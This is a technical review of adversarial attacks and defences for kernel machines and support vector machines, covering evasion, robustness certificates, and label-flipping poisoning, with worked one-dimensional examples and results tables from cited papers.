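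For clean data, Ribeiro and colleagues set δ in proportion to 1/√n. As in the linear case, this choice does not require knowing the noise level. On several regression data sets, this default predicted as well as or better than ridge regression with a cross-validated penalty. It did worse on an artificial non-smooth function, where its error with a Gaussian kernel fell roughly as n^(−0.13), compared with n^(−0.24) for ridge regression.

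They tested robustness by predicting the age of abalone, a shellfish, from eight measurements. The table gives the R² on test data.

| Training method | No attack | 2-norm attack of 0.1 | Infinity-norm attack of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Feature-space attack, default δ | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Feature-space attack, δ = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Feature-space attack, δ = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
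| Input-space attack, 2-norm | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.14 |
| Input-space attack, infinity-norm | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

A small δ made the predictions much more robust with almost no loss of performance on clean data. The larger δ further improved robustness to the infinity-norm attack but lowered R² on clean data by a third. Training directly on perturbed inputs did barely better than ridge regression, even against the type of attack used in training. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the feature-space problem is easier to optimise. If so, the comparison mainly shows that the input-space search worked badly. The paper gives two different budgets for the input-space baseline, 0.05 in the text and 0.1 in the table. None of these tests involved a classifier.

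### Penalising the gradient

Yadav and colleagues think feature-space bounds are often too conservative, so they work with the input instead. For a small change δ, f(x + δ) is approximately f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ, where the gradient ∇f(x) gives how fast the score changes with each feature. The gradient takes the place of w in a linear classifier, so an attack with a budget of ε lowers the score by about ε‖∇f(x)‖∗ and raises the loss by about that amount times the slope of the loss.

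The slope depends on f too, and the product of the slope and the gradient norm is generally not convex in f. Yadav and colleagues therefore replace the slope with its largest possible value, L, which is 1 for the logistic loss. For two classes, the training problem becomes

minimise over f:  Σᵢ loss(yᵢ f(xᵢ)) + Lε Σᵢ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖∗ + (λ/2)‖f‖²

The gradient at a fixed point is linear in f, so its norm is convex, which makes the whole objective convex. But the replacement applies the full penalty even at points that the classifier gets right by a wide margin, where the slope of the loss is close to zero. Approximating the score instead of the loss would avoid this. The resulting logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y f(x) + ε‖∇f(x)‖∗)), is already convex in f.

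The solution has the form

f(x) = Σᵢ [ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + βᵢ·∇ᵢk(x, xᵢ) ]

Here the αᵢ include the labels and can have either sign, and ∇ᵢk is the gradient of the kernel with respect to the training point xᵢ. The extra coefficients βᵢ, one per feature of each training point, let training flatten or tilt the score around that point. The formula requires a twice-differentiable kernel, which rules out the Laplacian kernel because it has a sharp peak at every training point.

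For infinity-norm attacks, the solver stores a simulated change for every training image. In each step, it takes a small batch of images, adjusts αᵢ and βᵢ to reduce the loss, moves the simulated changes in the direction of the current gradients, and clips them to the range [−ε, ε]. Training for two classes took about 15 minutes on one GPU, compared with 5 seconds for ordinary kernel logistic regression.

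The gradient penalty gives no guarantee because it limits the loss only under the linear approximation. The two-point example shows how far off the approximation can be. The table compares the largest drop in score from x = 0 with the two methods' estimates.

| Largest input change | Drop estimated from the gradient | True largest drop | Feature-space bound on the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.019 | 0.20 |
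| 0.5 | 0.037 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.075 | 1.00 | 1.60 |

The score is almost flat at the training point and then falls steeply, so the gradient there is a poor predictor of the drop. The feature-space bound is always at least as large as the true drop, but for the smallest change it is ten times as large.

### More than two classes

With C classes, the score is a list of C numbers, and the coefficients βᵢ for each training point form a table with one row per feature and one column per class. Yadav and colleagues proved that the linearised problem has an optimal solution in which each table is the product of one column and one row. For 60,000 training images of 784 pixels in ten classes, this reduces the number of coefficients from 471 million to 48 million.

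But the average of two such tables usually lacks the structure, so the set of allowed classifiers is not convex even though the objective is. Allowing every table would restore convexity but require almost ten times as many coefficients. Yadav and colleagues keep the structure and use an approximate method that trains with unrestricted tables for one or two passes through the data, then replaces each table with a nearby product. Finding the nearest products is also a nonconvex problem, and the whole procedure took about 24 hours, compared with 30 seconds for ordinary training.

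They tested the result on KMNIST, a collection of handwritten Japanese characters, after training with a budget of 16/255 per pixel, where pixels range from 0 to 1. The classifier correctly classified 88.4% of unaltered test images and 82.4% under a gradient attack with a budget of 20/255. However, ordinary kernel logistic regression with a Gaussian kernel had 73.4% robust accuracy at twice that attack budget, so much of the robustness may come from the base classifier. On FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing images, the adversarially trained version had the lowest clean accuracy of the models compared.

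### Enclosing the legitimate class

A designer can also try to make a kernel machine more robust by choosing the kernel and its parameters, without changing how the machine is trained. An RBF kernel is close to zero for inputs far from all the training data, so their scores approach the offset b. If b has the sign of the legitimate class, an attacker can evade the classifier by making a malicious input unlike anything in the training set.

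Suppose the point at 0 in the example is malicious and the point at 2 is legitimate. If the offset changes from 0 to −0.1, an attacker at −0.5 can evade detection by moving left by about 1.0, away from both points, whereas reaching the legitimate side on the right requires moving about 1.4. With an offset of +0.1, the classifier labels inputs far from both points as malicious, so the attacker can evade detection only by moving right.

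Russu and colleagues (2016) recommended that secure kernel machines use boundaries that enclose the legitimate data. They found that the choice of kernel was crucial for detecting spam and PDF malware, and that penalizing the two kinds of error unequally and choosing suitable kernel parameters helped produce such boundaries. An enclosing boundary may also flag new kinds of legitimate input, for example when a mail filter's users start writing about new subjects.

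### Narrow kernels and blinded attacks

The width of an RBF kernel shrinks as γ grows. Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, trained SVMs with different kernel widths and attacked them by following the gradient for up to 30 steps. On the handwritten digits 1 and 2, the attack turned every 1 into a 2 at γ = 0.05, but only 90% of them at γ = 0.1 and 36% at γ = 0.125. Accuracy on unaltered digits stayed between 99.5% and 99.8%. When the attack was used to disguise spam as legitimate mail, its success rate fell from 42% at γ = 0.2 to 13% at γ = 100, while accuracy stayed at about 91%.

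Han and Rubinstein also tried to predict these success rates without running an attack. They measured the share of support vectors that have a support vector of the other class within 2/√γ. A low share usually went with a low success rate, but a high share could be misleading. In one test on digits from postal envelopes, the share was 100% but the attack succeeded only 25% of the time.

A gradient attack can fail even when a classifier is not robust. With a narrow kernel, scores and gradients are close to zero in large regions between the classes, and an attack may stall there or head the wrong way, like the attacker at −0.5. To avoid this in problems with several classes, Han and Rubinstein divided the score of the current class by the score of the runner-up and followed the gradient of this ratio. If the two classes in the example have separate scores of exp(−x²) and exp(−(x − 2)²), the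 ratio is exp(4 − 4x). This decreases as x increases, so the attacker at −0.5 now moves right, towards the boundary.

Ordinary gradient descent succeeded about 24% of the time against SVMs trained on all ten digits with γ = 0.5, while the ratio attack succeeded 100% of the time. The successful changes had an average 1-norm of 17 to 18, slightly less than the 19 to 21 that the same attack needed against linear SVMs. The narrow kernel had hindered gradient descent but added no robustness that this experiment could detect. The ratio attack was less effective on the envelope digits because the runner-up's score was often negative, though it still raised the success rate from 38% to 71%. It does not work with two classes, since one score is then the negative of the other and the ratio is always −1, so the two-class results rely on gradient descent alone.

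Yadav and colleagues also found that less smooth kernels had higher robust accuracy on three of four image datasets. Narrower Laplacian kernels generally helped against strong attacks but could lower clean accuracy. To check whether attacks were failing because the gradients were misleading, they used SPSA, which estimates the gradient from how the loss changes under small random changes to the input. If the true gradients were misleading, SPSA should do more damage than an attack that uses them.

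SPSA did less damage to kernel machines than the gradient attack did. On FashionMNIST with a budget of 8/255, Laplacian kernel ridge regression had a robust accuracy of 66% under the gradient attack and 79% under SPSA. However, SPSA exposed a problem in classifiers that approximate a Laplacian kernel with random features. On KMNIST, one such classifier appeared to have a robust accuracy of 85% at the same budget, but SPSA reduced it to 30%.

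SPSA is less informative about the flat regions that Han and Rubinstein describe. It estimates the slope by changing each pixel by at most 0.001, so it also finds almost no slope where the score is flat. The checks by Yadav and colleagues make one kind of blinded attack unlikely, but they don't rule out that a better search, such as the ratio attack, would succeed more often.

Narrow kernels are also harder to certify in feature space. In the two-point example, the boundary stays at x = 1 for every γ, so an attacker starting at 0 always has to move by 1. But the feature-space argument guarantees the prediction only for changes up to 0.93 at γ = 0.1, 0.53 at γ = 1, and 0.17 at γ = 10.

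### Certificates for kernel SVMs

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, derived a certificate from the largest gradient near an input. To change a prediction, an attacker has to bring the score from f(x) to zero. If the gradient's dual norm is at most G everywhere within a distance R of x, this takes a change of at least |f(x)|/G, as long as the change stays within R. The certified distance is therefore

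the largest value, over all R > 0, of min( |f(x)|/G(R), R )

A larger R covers more inputs, but G(R) grows with it. With several classes, the certificate is the smallest distance obtained by applying the formula to the difference between the winning score and each of the others. For a linear classifier, G(R) equals ‖w‖∗ for every R, so the formula gives the exact certificate, |f(x)|/‖w‖∗.

In the two-point example, the certified distance at x = 0 is 0.72, calculated from the exact largest gradient. That gradient is easy to find with one feature but hard with many. For a Gaussian kernel, Hein and Andriushchenko write the squared gradient as a sum over pairs of training points and bound each term separately. The resulting bound is valid but loose, because the worst input for one pair is usually not the worst for another. It reduces the certified distance in the example to 0.60, and Hein and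 Andriushchenko describe it as not very tight. It also requires a calculation for every pair of support vectors, so a model with 5,000 support vectors needs 25 million calculations per test input.

They also trained kernel machines and neural networks with a penalty on the differences between the gradients of the class scores. This increased both the certified distances and the size of the changes that actual attacks needed, with little or no loss of accuracy. The penalty is similar to Yadav and colleagues', but here they check the result with a certificate after training.

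Another approach is to bound the score directly. Ranzato and Zanella's *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (2019) builds on abstract interpretation, a technique from software verification that follows a whole set of inputs through a calculation at once. Its simplest form uses intervals. If an attacker can move the input at 0 by up to 0.5, exp(−x²) lies between 0.78 and 1, and exp(−(x − 2)²) lies between 0.002 and 0.105. The score is at least 1.02 × (0.78 − 0.105) = 0.69, so the prediction cannot change.

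The bound is exact here because the input 0.5 gives the worst value of both terms. When hundreds of support vectors lie on different sides of an input, no single change to the input gives the worst value of every term. Adding the separate worst values can then give a negative lower bound even when every allowed input has a positive score.

*Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach* (2023) treats certification as an optimisation problem in which the attacker minimises y f(x + δ) within the budget. The Lagrangian dual of this problem replaces the limit on δ with a penalty for exceeding it. Any value of the dual is a lower bound on the attacker's minimum, so a positive value certifies the prediction. Because a kernel score is not convex in the input, the best dual value may be well below the true minimum. A negative value is therefore inconclusive, and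 only a successful attack can show that the prediction is not robust.

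## How flipped training labels damage an SVM

A training point with a flipped label tends to lie far on the wrong side of the boundary, so it usually gets the largest coefficient an SVM allows, C. This cap limits the influence of each flipped point, but enough flips can still ruin the classifier.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose a spam filter has a single feature x and C = 1. The training data contain 10 legitimate messages at x = −1, 10 spam messages at x = 1, and 4 blatant spam messages at x = 5. The trained SVM has the score f(x) = x and makes no errors.

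If the attacker relabels blatant spam as legitimate, a filter with the score f(x) = x has a hinge loss of 6 on each relabelled message. A filter that scores every message −1 has no loss on messages labelled legitimate and a loss of 2 on each message still labelled spam. The table compares the two filters.

| Flipped messages | Total hinge loss of f(x) = x | Total hinge loss of f(x) = −1 | Result of training |
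|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 28 | f(x) = x |
| 3 at x = 5 | 18 | 22 | f(x) = x |
| 4 at x = 5 | 24 | 20 | f(x) = −1 |
| 4 at x = 1 | 8 | 20 | f(x) = x |

Three flips at x = 5 have no effect, but a fourth makes the filter let all spam through. Four flips at x = 1 have no effect. Location matters because w = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, so a flipped message at x = 5 can contribute −5 to the weight, while a correctly labelled message at −1 or 1 can contribute at most 1. Changing C does not help, because it changes the upper limit on αᵢ for flipped and correctly labelled messages alike. With four flips at x = 5, training gives f(x) = −1 for every value of C.

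### The attacker's two-level problem

Let yᵢ be the correct labels, zᵢ the labels after the attack, and f_z the SVM trained on them. An attacker who can flip at most L labels wants to

maximise over z:  the test error of f_z

subject to:  f_z is the SVM trained on the points xᵢ with labels zᵢ, and zᵢ ≠ yᵢ for at most L points

The inner problem, training the SVM, is convex, but the outer problem is to choose a combination of labels, and each combination requires training a new SVM. Xiao and colleagues replace the unknown test error with the regularised hinge loss on the training points with their correct labels, but the problem is still NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in general.

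Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (2012), tried to find the most damaging 20 flips among 300 training points by checking every combination. There are more than 7 × 10³⁰ combinations, and the researchers stopped the program after a month on a 12-core workstation. Choosing flips one at a time by their immediate effect is unreliable. In the spam example, none of the first three flips moves the boundary.

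When C is very small, it is easy to find the fewest label flips that change a single prediction. Every coefficient then equals C, so an SVM without an offset predicts the sign of Σᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x). *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses this fact. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its term, so the attacker should flip the labels of the terms that support the current prediction, largest first, until the sum changes sign. For a message at x = 1 in the spam example, with a linear kernel, the terms are twenty 1s and four 5s, which sum to 40. Flipping the four 5s brings the sum to zero and one more flip makes it negative, so the attacker needs five flips. This method does not find the flips that cause the most errors across a test set.

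When a model learns by gradient steps, a flip also affects every later step. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) describes an attacker who can flip a limited share of the labels under their control in each batch. The attacker chooses flips that push the current update away from the honest gradient or towards chosen parameters.

### Heuristics for choosing flips

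Xiao and colleagues compared four ways to find damaging flips without checking every combination:

- The loss-difference method looks for labels that have a high loss under the original SVM but a low loss under the retrained one. It allows fractional flips and alternates between retraining the SVM and updating the flips.
- Continuous relaxation lets each label take any value in a range, follows the gradient that increases the loss on the correct labels, and gradually converts the largest changes into flips.
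- Boundary tilting generates random sets of flips and keeps the one that turns the boundary most. It favours points that the original SVM classifies confidently, and coordinates the flips in the two classes so that they turn the boundary the same way.
- The correlated-clusters method starts from single flips and builds larger sets by trying random additions and keeping those that cause the most errors. It takes much more computation than the other methods.

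All four assume that the attacker knows the training data and the learning algorithm, and that every label is equally easy to flip.

### Measured damage

Xiao and colleagues first trained SVMs on 200 artificial points with two features and flipped 20 labels. On data with a parabolic boundary, the correlated clusters attack raised the test error of an SVM with an RBF kernel from 2.5% to 21.75%.

They then took 500 training points and 500 test points from each of five public data sets, and chose C and the kernel width by cross-validation. With 20% of the labels flipped, the four heuristics raised the error close to 50%, no better than guessing. The error barely reached 30% when labels were flipped at random, or when the flipped points were those nearest to or farthest from the boundary. Flipping the farthest points worked fairly well against linear SVMs but not against RBF ones, which fits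 the fact that a point's influence under an RBF kernel fades with distance.

The 2012 experiments measured how many label flips the loss-difference method needs to reach 50% error. The table gives the results with 300 training points for the four data sets in both papers.

| Data set | Linear SVM: random flips | Linear SVM: chosen flips | RBF SVM: random flips | RBF SVM: chosen flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
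| acoustic | 42.5% | 17.4% | 22.6% | 7.8% |
| dna | 43.5% | 43.2% | 46.7% | 19.2% |
| ijcnn1 | 38.2% | 17.6% | 25.0% | 10.4% |
| seismic | 41.3% | 28.1% | 29.3% | 9.6% |

Against linear SVMs, the simple strategy of flipping the farthest points did about as well as the loss-difference method. It needed fewer flips on four of the ten data sets in the full experiment and tied on one. Against RBF SVMs, the loss-difference method needed fewer flips on all ten.

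These figures probably exaggerate the weakness of RBF kernels. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert set C to 1 without tuning it, and some of their RBF classifiers seem to have been poor before the attack. On one data set, flipping 2.5% of 100 labels at random was enough to reach 50% error. The share of flips needed also grew with the size of the training set. On the acoustic data, it rose from 2.9% with 100 points to 7.8% with 300 for the RBF kernel, but stayed at about 17% for the linear SVM. In the 2015 experiments, with tuned parameters and 500 points, the two kernels behaved similarly.

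An RBF kernel offers no special protection against flipped labels. Earlier theorists had recommended bounded kernels such as the RBF because they limit how much a small change in the training data can alter the classifier. Xiao and colleagues point out that this bound helps against extreme feature values, which a label-flipping attacker does not use. A few well-placed flips may even bend a curved boundary more easily than a straight one.

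### Random flips in theory

Random flips do less harm because they rarely change which label is in the majority. If an input has the label +1 with probability p, and each label flips independently with probability ρ, the observed label is +1 with probability (1 − 2ρ)p + ρ. With ρ = 20%, a probability of 90% becomes 74%, still above one half. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) explains that a classifier flexible enough to represent any boundary can therefore still learn the right one from enough data.

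Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, studied boosting, which combines simple classifiers in a weighted vote and so produces a linear classifier of their outputs. They proved that for every loss in a broad convex class, and any flip rate between 0 and 50%, there is a set of four perfectly separable points, two of which the classifier gets wrong when trained on randomly flipped labels. The proof requires a smooth loss, such as the logistic loss, but their construction can also defeat the hinge loss.

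Random label flips can make an SVM misclassify points it would otherwise classify correctly. In one example, a linear classifier with no offset or regulariser is trained on the points (1, 0), (0.1, 0.5) and two copies of (0.1, −0.1), all with the label +1. Weights of (10, 0) give every point a score of at least 1, so the hinge loss is zero. If 20% of the labels flip at random, a large first weight produces a large loss on the flipped copies of (1, 0). The expected hinge loss is now lowest at weights of (1, 1.8), with a total of 2.90 over the four points. The best weights that ignore the second feature, (1, 0), classify every point correctly but have a loss of 3.22. Minimising the expected loss therefore misclassifies both copies of (0.1, −0.1), which get a score of −0.08.

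Long and Servedio also proved that neither stopping the training early nor limiting the sum of the absolute weights to a value fixed in advance prevents such failures. They tested three boosting algorithms on artificial data with 21 features and 10% of the labels flipped at random. A majority vote of the features would have classified every point correctly, but the algorithms had average training errors of 27% to 33%.

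A strong 2-norm penalty can help against flipped labels, according to van Rooyen and colleagues. When C is very small, the weights of an SVM without an offset are proportional to Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. On average, random flips multiply this sum by 1 − 2ρ, which shrinks it without changing its direction. In the four-point example, the sum is (1.3, 0.3) before the flips, and weights in that direction classify every point correctly.

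This robustness means only that the noisy and clean data lead to the same classifier, which may be a poor one. Under such a strong penalty, raising the score of a point that is already correct counts as much as correcting an error. The penalty also doesn't prevent damage from flips chosen by an attacker. In the one-dimensional spam example, four such flips reduce the sum from 40 to 0.

Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, argue that the problem is linear classifiers rather than convex losses. This agrees with the result for flexible classifiers, but it doesn't much help a designer who needs a linear one.

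### Chosen flips in theory

Convex losses can work poorly when the flip rate varies between inputs, even if it stays below a fixed limit everywhere. *Efficient Learning of Linear Separators under Bounded Noise* (2015) proves that minimising the hinge loss can then leave extra error that no amount of data removes, however low that limit is.

An attacker can go further by concentrating the flips on points far from the origin. *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues, 2020) studies this attack on normally distributed inputs. If the best linear classifier has an error of opt on the corrupted data, minimising any convex loss gives an error of at least a constant times opt√(log(1/opt)). Using a nonconvex sigmoid loss instead keeps the error within a constant factor of opt.

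For normally distributed data, the extra factor is modest, about 2.1 at opt = 1%, ignoring constants. It is larger when extreme inputs are more common. For one heavy-tailed family, the bound is proportional to opt^(2/3), which is about 4.6% at opt = 1%. As in the spam example, flipped points far from the others do the most damage.

Under other conditions, an SVM can tolerate many label flips chosen by an attacker. In *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization*, Talwar (2020) considers inputs of length at most 1 with d features, where a linear classifier separates the correctly labelled points with a margin of somewhat more than 1/√d. If each class is also spread fairly evenly in all directions, the attacker can flip some constant share of the labels with almost no effect on accuracy.

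The proof compares how strongly the flipped and correct points pull on the weights. When the inputs point in many directions, the pulls of the flipped points partly cancel. In 10,000 dimensions, 1,000 flipped points of length 1 have a combined pull of roughly 1,000/√10,000 = 10, even if the attacker chooses which ones to flip. The correct points must also be dense, meaning that in any direction most have many others with similar scores. If the SVM misclassified one such point, it would also incur losses on many of its neighbours, and their combined pull would outweigh that of the flipped points. In the spam example, all the points lie on one line, so the pulls of the four flipped messages add up in full.

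Talwar's theorem does not specify the size of the tolerable share, and it does not cover kernel SVMs. Without the assumption about how the data are spread, the guarantee is much weaker. Talwar cites a result that minimising a convex loss can tolerate only a share of corrupted points proportional to the margin times the target error. With a margin of 0.1 and a target error of 1%, that share is around 0.1%, ignoring constants.

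Having far more features than training points can also help. In that setting, Chatterji and Long (2020) proved in *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime* that the classifier with the widest margin can be close to optimal even if an adversary chose which labels to flip. Their assumptions about the data cover the case where each class is normally distributed. For attackers who can change inputs as well as labels, Shen (2024) proved in *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* that a reweighted hinge loss can tolerate a constant fraction of corrupted points under similar conditions on the margin and distribution.

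### Why some data sets resist poisoning

In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for properties that make real data hard to poison. Their attacker adds new points with any label instead of flipping the labels of existing points. For normally distributed data with one feature, they proved that the best attack puts all the added points at the two ends of the allowed range, with the wrong labels.

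The damage has an upper bound for data with any number of features. Let S be the range of w·x over the points the attacker may add, where w is the weight vector of the clean SVM. Ignoring the regulariser, if the attacker adds a share ε of points, the poisoned SVM's test error is at most the clean SVM's expected hinge loss plus ε(1 + S). With a clean loss of 0.05, ε = 3% and S = 6, the bound is 0.05 + 0.03 × 7 = 26%. With S = 100 and the other values unchanged, the bound is uninformative because it exceeds 100%.

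The bound suggests that data are safer when the classes are far apart, each class has little spread, and the attacker cannot add extreme points. Suya and colleagues tested this by running several attacks on linear SVMs, with ε = 3% and no defence. The table gives the increase in test error from the strongest attack, in percentage points. It also gives the distance between the two classes' average scores, divided separately by the within-class standard deviation and by S.

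| Data set | Error before attack | Increase in error | Distance / standard deviation | Distance / S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST digits 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census income) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST digits 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish (images) | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron spam | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
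| Enron spam, filtered | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

High accuracy before the attack did not predict resistance to poisoning. The researchers removed the 3% of messages nearest the boundary to make the filtered version of the Enron data. This cut the original error to 0.2% but left the SVM just as easy to poison. The Adult data were hard to poison despite an original error of 21.5%. However, the two ratios in the table use only test points that the clean SVM classified correctly. Including the points it misclassified made the ratios a poorer guide to the increase in error on the Adult data.

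Suya and colleagues acknowledge that seven data sets can show only a correlation. An attacker who only flips labels is also more limited, because they can mislabel only existing training points. The relevant range is therefore the range of those points, so a few extreme but genuine messages, like those at x = 5 in the example, can be enough to make an SVM vulnerable.

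## Training methods that resist flipped labels

In an ordinary SVM, a point with a flipped label usually has the maximum influence, while most of the correctly labelled points around it have none. Several defences try to spread influence more evenly. Others change the loss, clean the data, train against simulated flips or certify individual predictions.

### Correcting the kernel matrix

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011), in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, changed the SVM's dual problem to allow for labels that flip independently, each with probability μ. Labels enter that problem mainly through the products yᵢyⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ). For two different points, flipping one label reverses the sign of the product and flipping both restores it, so the average product is (1 − 2μ)² times the observed one. For a point paired with itself, the labels always cancel and the product stays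 the same. With S = 4μ(1 − μ), the factor (1 − 2μ)² equals 1 − S, and the corrected problem is

minimise over α:  ½(1 − S) Σᵢⱼ αᵢ αⱼ yᵢ yⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + ½ S Σᵢ αᵢ² k(xᵢ, xᵢ) − Σᵢ αᵢ

subject to the usual constraints. The middle term is new, and it penalises large coefficients. For a given total, a sum of squares is smallest when all the coefficients are equal, so training tends to turn more points into support vectors and give them more similar coefficients. A flip rate of 10% gives S = 0.36.

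At μ = 50%, S is 1 and the first term disappears. With an RBF kernel and equal numbers of each label, every training point then gets the same coefficient. The score becomes a weighted vote of the training labels, where each label's weight is its point's similarity to the new input.

The designer has to estimate μ, and an attacker does not flip labels independently of one another. The method is a heuristic even for random flips, because training on an average matrix is not the same as averaging the classifiers that different flips would produce.

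### Least-squares SVM

The least-squares SVM replaces the hinge loss with a squared error:

minimise over w and b:  ½ w·w + (C/2) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²

At the optimum of a least-squares SVM, each training point contributes C(yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) times its features to w. Every point whose score differs from its label therefore influences w, which is why researchers have considered this classifier as a defence. But the influence grows with the error without limit.

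The least-squares SVM gives every point some influence, but this does not guarantee more robustness. In the one-dimensional spam example, it fails at the third flip at x = 5, when the spam at x = 1 gets a slightly negative score for every value of C. The ordinary SVM does not fail until the fourth flip.

### Infinity-norm SVM on sample coefficients

Demontis, Biggio and colleagues (2017), in *Infinity-norm Support Vector Machines against Adversarial Label Contamination*, limited the largest sample coefficient directly. Their score is f(x) = Σⱼ αⱼ k(xⱼ, x) + b, where αⱼ can have either sign, and training is a linear program:

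minimise over α, b, ξ and t:  t + C Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to:  yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every training point i

−t ≤ αⱼ ≤ t for every training point j

This is the infinity-norm SVM from the spam and PDF evasion tests, but it uses an input's similarities to the training points instead of its features. The program also accepts similarity measures that are not valid kernels. Most coefficients end up at t or −t, so classifying a new input requires comparing it with almost every training point.

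Xu and colleagues proved that norm penalties are equivalent to a shared attack budget, and Demontis and colleagues cite this result to justify the penalty. They describe a few flipped labels as sparse noise and conclude that the infinity norm is the best penalty. But the theorem concerns changes to inputs. Applied here, it shows that the penalty protects against an attacker who changes a few of the similarities in the kernel matrix, and flipping a label changes none of them.

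The argument is therefore an analogy. If the classifier stays fixed, flipping the label of point i changes yᵢ f(xᵢ) by 2|f(xᵢ)|, which depends on the score f(xᵢ) and not on the largest coefficient. Wasserstein training covers flips if it assigns a finite distance to changing a label, and it then discourages very high scores.

### Tests of balanced influence

Demontis and colleagues first compared the methods on artificial data with two features. They used the boundary-tilting attack to flip 18 of the 60 training labels, then tested on 40 points.

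| Classifier | C | Test error before the attack | Test error after 18 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 1 | 3% | 60% |
| Kernel-matrix correction | 1 | 5% | 48% |
| Least-squares SVM | 0.01 | 3% | 38% |
| Infinity-norm SVM | 0.01 | 3% | 15% |

With 40 test points, the errors of 38% and 15% correspond to 15 and 6 mistakes on a single data set. The comparison also does not separate the type of penalty from its strength, because the two most successful methods used a C one hundred times smaller. The experiment did not include an ordinary SVM with C = 0.01, which with an RBF kernel would have weighted every training point equally. If the labels are balanced and the offset is zero, no score can exceed 60 × 0.01 = 0.6, so every point violates the margin and gets the coefficient 0.01.

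The kernel correction also had an unsuitable setting. Demontis and colleagues used S = 0.1, which corresponds to a flip rate of 2.6% in the formula above, although the attacker had flipped 30%. A rate of 30% would give S = 0.84. (They define S as μ(1 − μ), but that can never exceed 0.25 and their later tests use S = 0.5, so the factor of 4 is probably missing.)

They then used six public data sets: ionosphere, breast cancer, heart disease, diabetes, liver disorders and sonar. They split each set five times, with 60% for training and 40% for testing, and flipped up to half of the labels at random or with the tilting attack. They tried four values of C from 0.001 to 100 for every classifier. The least-squares and infinity-norm SVMs did best at low values of C and were the most secure under both attacks. The best C varied between data sets, but Demontis and colleagues conclude that the infinity-norm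 SVM was more secure on all six. This is better evidence than the small example because they tested every classifier with the same values of C, although the same C regularises some methods more strongly than others.

The last test used about 12,000 malicious and 5,000 harmless PDF files. Its 736 features counted how often the JavaScript in each file called particular functions. The infinity-norm SVM had the highest accuracy under the tilting attack. Accuracy is a lenient measure here because a classifier that labeled every file malicious would be right about 71% of the time.

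### How the infinity norm treats a flipped label

A direct calculation, which Demontis and colleagues do not give, shows how the infinity-norm SVM can resist flips in a simple case. Suppose the two labels are equally common and the penalty is so strong that every training point violates the margin. Each hinge loss is then 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ), and for n training points the objective becomes

t + C (n − Σⱼ αⱼ vⱼ), where vⱼ = Σᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

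The offset drops out because the labels balance. Each vⱼ is a similarity-weighted vote on point j's label by all the training points, including j. For any limit t on coefficient size, the objective is lowest when every coefficient has size t and the same sign as vⱼ. If C Σⱼ|vⱼ| is greater than 1, increasing t lowers the objective until the first points reach the margin, where the calculation stops being exact.

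In an ordinary SVM, a point can only shift the boundary in favour of its own label, but in the infinity-norm SVM, the labels of its neighbours can outweigh its own. Suppose the kernel is RBF and a point's label has been flipped to −1, while its three nearest neighbours have the correct label +1 and a similarity of 0.6 to it. If all other points are far away, the sum of the labels, weighted by similarity to the flipped point, is −1 + 3 × 0.6 = 0.8. The sum is positive, so the flipped point gets a positive coefficient and supports the correct class.

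This fails when flips are close together. If all four points have a similarity of 0.6 to each other and two of them have flipped labels, the vote on each flipped point is −1 − 0.6 + 1.2 = −0.4, so both keep the wrong sign. With three flips, the vote on the remaining correct point is 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, so that point gets the wrong sign too.

Rare random flips are often isolated, but an attacker can flip a cluster of labels. The four flips at x = 5 in the spam example form such a cluster, and with a linear kernel they defeat the infinity-norm SVM just as they defeat the ordinary one.

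### The unhinged loss

The vote vⱼ is also the score of a simpler classifier. Van Rooyen and colleagues proposed the unhinged loss, 1 − y f(x), which is the hinge loss without the cut-off at zero. With the usual ½ w·w penalty and no offset, training has the closed-form solution

f(x) = C Σᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x)

Every training point has the same coefficient, C, so this is the plain vote again. In the simple case above, the infinity-norm SVM effectively replaces each training label with the unhinged classifier's prediction for that point, and then takes a second vote.

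If labels flip at random with probability ρ, the expected unhinged loss is 1 − (1 − 2ρ) y f(x). The flips make this loss fall more slowly as y f(x) increases, but it still falls. At a point with y f(x) = 5, for example, a flip rate of 20% raises the expected unhinged loss from −4 to −2. The same flip rate raises the expected hinge loss from 0 to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, and the hinge loss then keeps rising as y f(x) increases further.

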